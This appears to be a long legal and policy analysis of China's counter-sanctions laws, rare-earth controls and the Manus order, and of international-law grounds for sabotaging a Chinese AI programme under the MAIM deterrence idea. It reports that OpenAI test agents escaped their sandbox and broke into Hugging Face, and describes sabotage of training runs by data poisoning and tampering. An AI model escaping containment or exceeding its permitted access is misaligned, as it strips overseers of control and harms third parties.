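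In April 2026 the State Council issued two more sets of regulations. Order 834 limits the gathering of information about Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). Order 835 counters "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" and covers more than sanctions. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* lists penalties that include fines, limits on sending data into or out of China, and bans on entering or leaving the country. Serious violations can lead to prosecution under existing criminal law.

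Beijing used Order 835 within a month. On 15 May the Ministry of Justice forbade any organisation or individual to help with a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the wording sets no geographical limit, though it is unclear what the ministry expects of people outside China. The ministry objected mainly to European demands for information held in China. A law on cross-border corruption, adopted in November 2026, may have a similar effect on bribery cases. The law's published draft barred people in China from giving evidence to foreign investigators without official consent, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper.

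### Rare-earth rules that reach abroad

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, weapons and chipmaking machinery, so its export rules can affect companies beyond the reach of its courts. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced that companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods, even from one foreign country to another, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The ministry would normally refuse licences for military use, and would decide case by case where the goods were for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

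These rules were not in force at the start of December 2026. The part covering foreign-made goods was due to begin on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended the whole package in November 2025, after Xi and Donald Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese news site UDN (2026), the suspension covers six announcements, including controls on industrial diamonds, battery materials and five rare earths.

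Exporters still need the licences China introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). Beijing has also suspended until 27 January 2027 its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that the separate ban on exports for American military use remains.

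Beijing defends the rare-earth rules on national security grounds, as Washington does its chip controls. China had defended its earlier rare-earth quotas as conservation measures, but the WTO ruled against them in 2014.

### The WTO complaint over chips

China filed its complaint against the American chip controls, case DS615, on 12 December 2022. It relied partly on the WTO's general ban on export restrictions, which the controls plainly breach unless an exception applies. Article XXI of the main trade agreement lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances that include supplying armed forces and war "or other emergency in international relations". Washington agreed to consultations but argued that the words "which it considers" leave the judgment entirely to each government and bar any WTO panel from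 reviewing it.

WTO panels have rejected that argument. In 2019 a panel on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could check whether the listed circumstances existed and whether the government was acting in good faith. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint about the chip controls, other panels, including one in a case brought by China, examined the security defence for themselves and ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

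China could therefore expect a panel to hear its case, though it might lose. The clause on supplying armed forces covers goods that do so "directly or indirectly", and it fits advanced chips better than steel. Washington says the PLA wants such chips for weapons design and military AI. But the controls also stop sales to Chinese internet companies and universities, so a panel would have to decide how indirect the military supply could be.

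In 2025 the case was still at the consultation stage because China had not asked for a panel. China has little reason to hurry. Washington has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave the ruling without effect, as the United States did after the steel rulings. A strict ruling on Article XXI might also count against China's own mineral controls. In the meantime, Beijing can accuse Washington of refusing to be judged, the same complaint Manila makes about Beijing in the South China Sea.

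### The order to undo the Manus sale

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Its founders are Chinese, and the company moved from China to Singapore in June 2025. That December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons and did not name Meta.

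Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the order blocking Meta's purchase of Manus is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. The NDRC was applying its 2021 rules on the security review of foreign investment, which cover indirect investment in China. Beijing could therefore argue that buying the Singapore company also meant buying a business rooted in China. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to a legal entity, which suggests that officials gave more weight to where the founders and technology came from than to where the company was registered.

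Meta replied that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). Meta and the founders then obeyed the order, according to an Economist article that Infobae published in Spanish. The exit ban on the two co-founders had given Beijing leverage over the deal that no foreign court could remove.

Washington uses similar powers. In 2016 Barack Obama blocked a Chinese buyer from taking over the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, and the whole purchase collapsed. American officials have also made Chinese owners sell companies they had already bought, such as the dating app Grindr. Like Chinese officials, they publish few reasons. But they did not stop the executives involved from travelling during the reviews. China's restriction on travel is the hardest part of the Manus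 case to defend.

### The refinery order

The Manus order kept technology under Chinese control and did not concern foreign sanctions. Five days later, the Commerce Ministry used the Blocking Rules for the first time, against US sanctions on Iranian oil purchases. On 24 April the US Treasury had sanctioned a refinery in Dalian owned by Hengli Petrochemical, accusing it of buying Iranian crude, including some sold for the benefit of Iran's armed forces. Washington had already sanctioned four other Chinese refiners on similar grounds. Americans may not deal with a sanctioned company, and foreign banks that do so risk sanctions themselves.

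In its order of 2 May, the ministry declared that the sanctions on all five "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed". A spokesperson said that China opposes unilateral sanctions that lack UN authorisation and have no basis in international law. That is too broad as a general rule, because the International Court of Justice found in *Nicaragua* that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty obliges it to continue. Washington can therefore forbid Americans to deal with Hengli. Threatening foreign banks for handling trade between China and Iran is much harder to justify, and the European Union also regards such secondary sanctions as unlawful. The UN's sanctions on Iran never banned buying its oil.

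Hengli denied ever having traded with Iran and did not rely on the order for protection. It cut its stake in its Singapore trading arm from 100 to 5 per cent, Chinese local government bodies took the rest, and Hengli said it would seek the removal of the sanctions. Refiners like Hengli can manage without dollars better than large state companies can, and their banks can settle payments in yuan, which American officials find harder to trace (Fortune (2026)).

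### Two laws, one company

A foreign bank with a branch in Shanghai and one of the refiners as a customer has no safe choice. If it freezes the account, it breaks the ministry's order and the refiner can sue. If it keeps making payments, the US Treasury may cut it off from the dollar system, because American regulators do not accept a foreign blocking law as permission to ignore sanctions. The bank can ask Beijing for an exemption on grounds of exceptional hardship, but by applying it would reveal that it wants to comply with the sanctions. It could also give a commercial reason for closing the account, and the refiner would then have to prove that the real reason was the sanctions.

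Chinese companies have begun to use the courts. According to the Economist article, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup face claims in China totalling $44 million because they froze the assets of a sanctioned Chinese oil trader on the Treasury's orders. In June 2026 China's Supreme People's Court cited the new laws in ruling against a Singaporean company that had refused to deliver electronics to a sanctioned firm in Hong Kong. The second case is closer to the chip dispute, since a foreign supplier that broke a contract to deliver AI hardware because of American rules could face a similar claim. The supplier would have to take the claim seriously if it had assets in China.

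Chinese competition law can create the same conflict. In 2020 the market regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, on condition that it kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, after Washington had forbidden Nvidia to sell China its best chips, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of the purchase. It did not say publicly which condition it believed Nvidia had broken, so the link to the export controls is an inference.

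Beijing has enforced these laws sparingly. Caixin Global expects Beijing to remain cautious in key sectors, where China still needs foreign companies (*Five Things to Know About China's Expanding Sanctions Shield*, 2026). Girardi, Hoefnagels and Kwak (2026), in *Reshaping the international legal order*, a study for a Dutch think tank, argue that such laws work mainly on companies that are uncertain and afraid of risk, and are much less effective where the legal position is clear. A Chinese penalty can shut a company out of the Chinese market, but it cannot put the same pressure on the world's banks as an American one, as the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong points out.

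### Lawsuits by prosecutors

China's legislature added another legal tool on 6 November 2026, when its standing committee adopted a law on public interest litigation by prosecutors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Prosecutors already sue polluters and sellers of unsafe food on the public's behalf. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) counts more than 1.22 million public interest cases between July 2015 and September 2025. Prosecutors settle most complaints before they reach court.

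Article 52 of the new law lets prosecutors sue over unlawful acts by foreign organisations and individuals that harm China's national or public interests. Legislators added the clause to the second draft in June to "enrich" China's legal tools in foreign-related cases, according to China Daily's *Revised draft law to secure natl interests* (2026). Article 3 limits civil suits to listed subjects such as the environment, personal data, monopolies and defence interests, but it is unclear from the text whether Article 52 is bound by that list. If it is, a prosecutor could not sue a chipmaker merely for obeying American export controls. Otherwise, almost any foreign act that officials considered unlawful and harmful might qualify.

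Nye (2026), in *Sued by the State, Judged by the State*, criticised the draft for leaving "national interest" undefined and for sending cases to courts that the prosecutors supervise. The final law still does not define the term, but it requires prosecutors to prove the unlawful act and the harm, lets defendants appeal, and bars investigators from detaining people or freezing assets. However, general civil procedure covers anything this law does not, and it allows a court to freeze a defendant's property before judgment. No prosecutor has yet used the clause. The older laws already let injured Chinese companies sue, so the clause's main effect may be to let prosecutors sue when no company wants to.

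### Borrowed methods

Chinese officials say they are following Western practice, and to a large extent they are. The Commerce Ministry pointed to other countries' blocking laws when it issued its own. The European Union has had one since 1996 and updated it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran. The United States has punished its own companies since the 1970s for joining the Arab League's boycott of Israel. China's October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods closely resemble the American rule that restricts foreign-made chips.

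China's laws differ from the European blocking law mainly in how far they reach and who applies them. The European law binds European companies, while Order 835 can apply to anyone. European companies mostly ignored their law and left Iran in 2018, because they feared losing the American market more than a fine at home. China can make a stronger threat, since many multinationals depend on it for customers and parts. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, so a foreign defendant has less reason to expect a fair hearing. Beijing also imposes unilateral measures of the kind it condemns, such as its restrictions on minerals and seafood in the dispute with Japan.

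Civilian bodies wrote and applied these laws in peacetime, and no public evidence links the laws to a military plan, so they are legal warfare only in the broader sense of the PLA's term. They serve purposes that PLA textbooks assign to legal warfare, such as imposing sanctions and preparing domestic law before a conflict. In a war over Taiwan, a foreign bank that froze Chinese assets on its government's orders could face lawsuits and penalties in China under laws already in force. Beijing also had an immediate commercial reason to write them. Henry Gao, a trade lawyer in Singapore quoted in the Economist article, traces Beijing's change of approach to December 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at Washington's request. He argues that the arrest showed China's leaders how exposed the country's main companies and their staff were to American law.

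## The legal case for disabling a Chinese AI programme, and Beijing's likely answers

A government needs little legal justification for export controls, which only withhold goods. It would need much more to break into a Chinese laboratory or destroy one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for being ready to do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

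### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

They write about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They see two dangers if one state builds it. If the state keeps control of the system, it might find its rivals' nuclear submarines or stop their missiles, and so cancel their deterrent. If it loses control, everyone's survival is at risk. The authors expect other states to disable such a project before it is finished. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

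The measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt training data, tamper with a model or make chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile or bomb attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and want the threat alone to be enough. They also want governments to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

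They also warn that an American crash programme for superintelligence would invite sabotage by China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Washington think tank IAPS, restates the whole argument with China as the state that feels threatened. If Washington established a legal ground for disabling a Chinese programme, Beijing could use it against American laboratories.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a strategic argument and offers no legal defence. But it calls what rivals would do "preventive sabotage", and most international lawyers reject preventive force. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) described states acting preemptively against projects they saw as "imminent threats to their survival". That sounds closer to anticipatory self-defence, but the law requires an imminent attack, and the paper describes a project.

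Most published criticism of MAIM is about strategy too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to hacking, deterrence would rest on threats of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Lawyers have written little about MAIM by name, and the closest legal study is older. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, summarise it in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, where they ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to train its AI.

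### Chinese comment

Comment on MAIM from Chinese officials or scholars is hard to find, at least in English, so the replies below are inferences from what Beijing has argued in other disputes.

Some Chinese writing comes close to the subject. An article from a research centre at Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly take AI system failures for hostile acts, and that in a crisis they may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Covert sabotage would make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it gives cover to many cyberattacks. A Chinese laboratory whose model failed for ordinary reasons would then have grounds to suspect the Americans. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, describes the United States and China as caught in a security dilemma,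 in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. Xiao was discussing military AI in general, but the description fits MAIM well.

### Five possible grounds

A Western government could try five legal grounds. Beijing has already rehearsed a reply to nearly all of them.

| Ground | Beijing's likely reply | Earlier case it would reuse | Is the reply good law? |
|---|---|---|---|
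| Anticipatory self-defence | China has not attacked and is not about to | Iraq in 1981, Iran in 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| Countermeasures | China has broken no rule, and the accusations lack evidence | Volt Typhoon | Yes on AI research, doubtful on hacking |
| Necessity | Washington helped to create the danger and had other options | The interrupted talks with Iran | Yes, against the United States |
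| Security Council authorisation | There is none | Iraq in 2003, the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 | Yes |
| Covert action below the use of force | Breaking into Chinese networks violates sovereignty | The National Time Service Center | Probably, where the operation does damage |

### Anticipatory self-defence

Suppose American intelligence learned that a Chinese project was weeks away from a system that could locate every American missile submarine, and that the PLA planned to use it at the start of a war over Taiwan. Once the system worked, the United States might have no deterrent left and no time to respond. Under the looser test that some American and British lawyers favour, those weeks could count as the last chance to stop an attack that Washington had good reason to expect.

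The argument depends on the war plan. Without it, the case rests only on a dangerous capability, as Israel's case for bombing the Osirak reactor did. Beijing would quote Resolution 487 and the American statement of 1981 that the capacity to destroy another state does not by itself justify defensive force. MAIM's trigger is a bid for dominance, which need not involve a planned attack. Corn and Jensen are looking for lawful ways to impede China, but they still conclude that its AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack.

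The attacker's case would also be difficult to prove. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe one another's progress towards superintelligence as reliably as MAIM requires. International inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, but governments still disagreed about what Tehran meant to do with it. There is no comparable public measure of a training run, and an attacker would have to show both how advanced the project was and how Beijing intended to use it.

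The danger of losing control of an AI system does not fit the law of self-defence. Article 51 concerns armed attacks, and China would not be attacking anyone if a Chinese system escaped its developers' control, even if the system did enormous harm.

Washington might instead treat earlier Chinese hacking as the armed attack. But hackers who have gained access to a power grid without disrupting it have probably not used force, let alone met the gravity test that CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* applies to an attack on a grid. Even if they had switched off the power, bombing an AI laboratory would not restore it, so the response would fail the requirement of necessity.

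Beijing can also draw on its own history. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy's officials sounded out Moscow, which was not interested, and President Johnson's officials decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb in October 1964 and has never used one in war. A Chinese diplomat could present this as proof that such fears are exaggerated. The argument would be rhetorically effective, although one feared programme turning out to be tolerable does not show that the next one will be.

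China's reply would be weaker than Iraq's in 1981 in one respect, because inspectors could vouch for Iraq but no international body inspects Chinese AI laboratories. Beijing would lose some sympathy as a result, but the lack of inspections would not make the laboratories lawful targets.

MAIM also has a legal problem before anyone attacks. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to act "must be common knowledge". But a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be unlawful. Nuclear deterrence at least threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a declared policy of striking data centres threatens a first use of force against a state that has attacked nobody. China has already accused Japan's prime minister of making an unlawful threat, on much weaker evidence.

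### Countermeasures

Washington would first have to identify a Chinese breach of international law. No treaty or customary rule forbids a country from developing advanced AI. Corn and Jensen accept that in most cases China's research does not amount to unlawful intervention in American affairs, which rules out the most direct argument for a breach.

Washington would have a stronger case if it relied on Chinese hacking. It could cite the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American utilities, or the copying of American models that it says Chinese companies carried out with their government's likely knowledge. It could add that such intrusions violate sovereignty as China itself defines it. American hackers might then degrade a Chinese training run until the intrusions stopped.

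But the United States has never accepted that definition. Under the US standard, Volt Typhoon gives no ground for countermeasures. Under China's definition it would be unlawful, but so would the intrusions that Beijing attributes to the National Security Agency. Washington could avoid this problem only by pointing to Chinese operations that had caused real harm.

The attack would also have the wrong purpose for a countermeasure. Countermeasures must end once the breach does, and they should be reversible as far as possible. A government that ruins a training run because the model would be too powerful wants the damage to last, whether or not the hacking stops. Secrecy is less of an obstacle, because the UN articles relax the duty to give notice in urgent cases and Britain does not accept that notice is always required before a response to covert hacking.

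Beijing would probably answer as it did over Volt Typhoon, by saying that the accusations lacked evidence. Private companies found the intrusions independently, so Beijing would have a better argument in saying that even proven hacking would not justify attacking an AI programme. Chinese officials may be reluctant to make that argument, because it would mean discussing the hacking as though it had happened.

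### The plea of necessity

Necessity suits the fear of losing control of AI better than any other legal ground, because a state can plead it even if no one has attacked it or breached an obligation to it. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards the coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and the International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. If scientists in many countries, including China, agreed that a particular training run would almost certainly produce a system nobody could control, and Beijing refused to stop it, sabotage that spoiled the run and hurt no one might be excusable.

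The Danube dam judgment partly supports this argument. The International Court of Justice said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but that a merely possible danger is not enough. Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, so no government could currently prove that this was certain to happen.

Beijing would have two other replies, both strong. One is that sabotage was not the only option. American and Chinese officials now have a dialogue about these risks, and in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China made a similar objection when the United States and Israel attacked Iran during negotiations.

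Beijing's other reply is that the United States helped create the danger and so cannot plead necessity. American companies lead the race to build these systems. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A Chinese lawyer could cite that remark to strong effect. Chinese laboratories have contributed to the danger too, but that would not make the American plea valid. A country with no advanced AI industry could plead necessity more credibly, though it would probably lack the means to act. In any case, necessity could not excuse bombing.

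### Security Council authorisation

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may act against any "threat to the peace" without finding that China has broken a rule. It could in principle decide that an uncontrolled AI project was such a threat, and then order sanctions or authorise force.

China would veto the resolution, and the Charter would allow it to. Parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. Permanent members can therefore block action against themselves, as the United States did after losing to Nicaragua. The realistic danger for Beijing is a vaguer text, on AI safety or the security of data centres, that a Western government might later stretch into permission to act. China vetoed Bahrain's draft on the Strait of Hormuz out of this concern, and would probably be as wary of any Council text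 on AI.

The General Assembly can recommend collective measures when the Council is blocked, but it cannot order them. Most of its members would also be wary of a rule that let powerful states shut down other countries' technology programmes.

### Covert action below the use of force

If none of these grounds works, a government may argue that it doesn't need one. Corn and Jensen take this position, which is the most plausible of the five arguments. They consider it unlikely that data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) would amount to a use of force. They also find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, just as no rule makes espionage unlawful in itself. The main limit is the ban on intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters that each is free to decide for itself. They conclude that carefully designed operations might stay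 within the law, though they say they are not recommending them.

They support this with a history of peacetime sabotage. Their best example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because no state has officially called it a use of force, though many lawyers do. Two other examples are weaker. Historians have doubted the story that doctored American software blew up a Soviet pipeline in the 1980s. German agents did destroy munitions in New York harbour in 1916, but an international claims commission held Germany responsible in 1939. States often commit sabotage, but that does not prove they regard it as lawful.

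Beijing would reply that the operation violated Chinese sovereignty, as it said of the alleged intrusion into the National Time Service Center. Its argument would be strongest if the operation physically damaged equipment or stopped it from working, since nearly all the governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule online would count that as a breach. Quietly worsening a model's performance would be less clearly a breach. An attack on a cooling system that burned out thousands of chips could amount to a use of force.

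MAIM weakens the American defence here. Corn and Jensen say that whether an operation counts as intervention depends on its intended outcome, and that corrupting data may be coercive if it is meant to dictate China's actions or take away one of its protected prerogatives. An isolated operation to gain a small technical advantage might not be coercive by this test. MAIM's declared aim is to make a rival give up a project, which is much closer to coercion. Economic and technological policy is also a standard example of what a country may decide for itself. If Washington had publicly adopted MAIM, any later sabotage would look like part of that plan.

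### China as the defender of shared rules

In all these replies, Beijing would want to appear to be defending general rules as well as its own laboratories. It has been building that position for three years. In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 Beijing followed it with an action plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

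Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* in the Italian newspaper La Verità.

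UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi used the occasion to warn against "overstretching the national security concept", The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reports. No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. A 2025 CGTN commentary said the proposal "insists on rules over chaos" and "affirms sovereignty". Beijing would want to draw the same contrast between rules and chaos after any act of sabotage.

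All this has modest legal value, because the equal right to develop AI is still a Chinese proposal and not binding law. Repeating it in treaties and joint statements might help to change that over many years, and Beijing has tried to do the same with its reading of Resolution 2758. The organisation's published aims cover access, training and safe use, but not inspections. To get its AI programme the kind of protection that Resolution 487 gave Iraq's reactor, China would need an agency able to certify what its laboratories were doing, and it has not proposed one.

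The political value is greater, since WAICO gives China a forum where the United States and its main allies are absent. At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official said that American and Israeli use of AI in the war had led to the deaths of 168 students at a school in Minab, and called for AI to be consistent with the UN Charter (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, an American critique of the war, says that the strike on a girls' school there reportedly killed nearly one hundred children. The strike is well known, but the Iranian official offered no evidence that AI was responsible. After an attack on a Chinese data centre, Beijing could expect its own accusations to be heard first in the same forum.

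### "Artificial intelligence" or "super intelligence"

Washington and Beijing use different names for what they are discussing. On 24 September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day, the White House said he and Trump had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but did not mention "super intelligence".

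The difference remained after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI". Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that "AI" remains under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

This may mean very little, because Trump and his officials now say "superintelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. But the word could matter in a legal dispute, because superintelligence is what MAIM's supporters say no rival can be allowed to build alone. Any government that pleaded self-defence or necessity would want a record of Beijing accepting that the technology was exceptional. "Artificial intelligence", discussed alongside tariffs, suggests an ordinary industry that any country may develop. No Chinese official has given this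 as the reason for the wording, which could also be habit.

The incident channel could have a clearer legal effect. If either side can quickly warn the other about a dangerous system, a government that sabotaged such a system without using the channel first would struggle to show that nothing else would have worked.

### The United States as the source of danger

American laboratories gave Beijing an obvious opportunity in July 2026. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on software vulnerabilities when some escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face examined the records with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), because leading American models had refused the task.

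Chinese state media took up this second part of the story. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, a Global Times article (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), quoted experts who said that blocking technology and building barriers could not address global AI risks. That turns the incident into an argument against American export controls. The article also exaggerates what the Chinese model did. *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, a review of Chinese coverage by the American newsletter ChinaTalk, found that GLM-5.2 had mostly helped to investigate the attack afterwards.

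The same review found that state-run accounts on the social network Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". But the Science and Technology Ministry's newspaper described the incident in neutral, technical language and did not call for any policy. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the security company 360, asked that reports of AI incidents separate confirmed facts from speculation, a standard that his company's reports on Volt Typhoon did not meet.

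Statements by Chinese officials are harder to find than press commentary. Even when warning about American models, the state security minister did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Beijing was preparing for Xi's visit that summer, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Officials may have avoided blaming Washington so as not to spoil the talks, a reason that would no longer apply after an act of sabotage.

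The accusation would be a strong legal answer to a plea of necessity, because it shows American companies contributing to the danger. It would be weaker as a charge against the American state, because OpenAI is a private company and its agents acted without instructions even from their own developers. Beijing would have to argue that Washington knowingly allowed harmful activity from its territory. That would be hard to show, because OpenAI had not foreseen the accident and the victim was not Chinese.

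The accusation also carries a risk for Beijing, because any evidence it offers that advanced AI escapes human control helps others argue that a Chinese project poses a grave peril. Chinese media have so far avoided this problem by suggesting that Chinese models are the safe ones, but they could not do so after an accident at a Chinese laboratory.

### Weak points in Beijing's own record

China's replies to the five grounds are mostly sound, so opponents would do better to attack its consistency. China claims to defend the UN Charter, yet it abstained when the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it has never called that invasion unlawful. It also still describes its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as a counterattack in self-defence, although Deng Xiaoping spoke at the time of teaching Vietnam a lesson. Punishing a neighbour is not self-defence under the Charter. But neither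 case changes the Charter's ban on the use of force, and Western governments that excused the strikes on Iran are badly placed to raise them.

Taiwan is more awkward for Beijing, because it concerns what China may do next. China would argue that a state may not attack another because it fears what that state will become. Yet the third condition in its own Anti-Secession Law allows force against Taiwan, even without an attack, once peaceful unification no longer seems possible. Beijing says the UN Charter's ban on force does not apply to Taiwan, but governments that disagree would conclude that China sets a stricter rule for others than for itself.

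China would also find it hard to present its AI programme as purely civilian. For years it has pursued military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between companies, universities and the PLA. In 2017 the government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Leading an industry is not the monopoly on power that MAIM is meant to prevent, and American companies work for the Pentagon too. Still, anyone who wanted to portray a Chinese laboratory as a military project could quote Chinese policy documents.

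Beijing's warning against overstretching national security is also hard to reconcile with the Manus order. Its strict view of cyber sovereignty fits poorly with the hacking that other governments attribute to it.

Beijing's rejection of the South China Sea award would probably hurt its case most. A government confident of its legal position can offer to let a court decide. The People's Republic has never accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, so neither could easily sue the other over an attack on a laboratory. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, and China might well have the votes. But China would then be asking judges to rule on when a state may strike first, which could affect its own plans for Taiwan, and it has spent a decade telling the Philippines that an adverse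 judgment is a worthless piece of paper.

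## How a legal campaign might run after an attack on a Chinese AI data centre

In this hypothetical case, a cyberattack stops a large training run at a data centre in western China. It also takes down patient records for several hospitals and payment systems for two regional banks, which are hosted in the same building. Doctors go back to paper, surgeons postpone operations, and for two days many people cannot pay by card. Nobody claims responsibility. Chinese officials suspect the United States, and Washington declines to comment.

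Beijing already has replies to most of the legal defences Washington might offer, but it would still have to decide where to make them and what it could gain. Smith gives the fullest account of how China might use law during a conflict. He mainly considers a war over Taiwan in which China moves first and the United States tries to intervene. After an attack on a Chinese data centre, China would be the injured party, so its legal position would be better and each stage Smith describes would serve a different purpose than in a Taiwan war.

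### The months before

Smith expects Beijing to use peacetime to spread the legal claims it will need later, which he calls shaping. Beijing has begun to do this for AI with its 2026 paper on cyber governance and its new AI cooperation organisation. It could go further by adding AI computing centres to its list of infrastructure that no state may sabotage, and by asking friendly governments to repeat the longer list in joint statements, as it has done over Taiwan. But Washington would then quote the same list whenever it caught Chinese hackers in an American power grid.

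Beijing could also publicise which hospitals and banks depend on a data centre, but that would tell rivals where the centre is and what it does. Data centre operators commonly rent space and computing power to many customers, so sharing a building is not in itself evidence of legal planning.

### The first days

China would first have to decide whether to acknowledge the attack. It could not hide failures at several hospitals, but it could blame them on a technical fault. Syria made a similar choice in 2007, when it denied that the building Israel had bombed was a reactor, and so gave up most of its grounds for complaint.

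To make a convincing accusation, Beijing would have to show what the attackers disrupted, which could reveal how large the training run was, which chips it used and whether the PLA was a customer. American export rules might bar the sale of some of those chips to China. If China published only its conclusions, outsiders would doubt them, as they doubted its earlier hacking accusations. Beijing could show friendly governments more evidence in private, but nobody else could check what they were vouching for.

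The UN Security Council would give China a quick public hearing, because nine votes are enough to hold a meeting, but Washington would veto any resolution condemning the United States.

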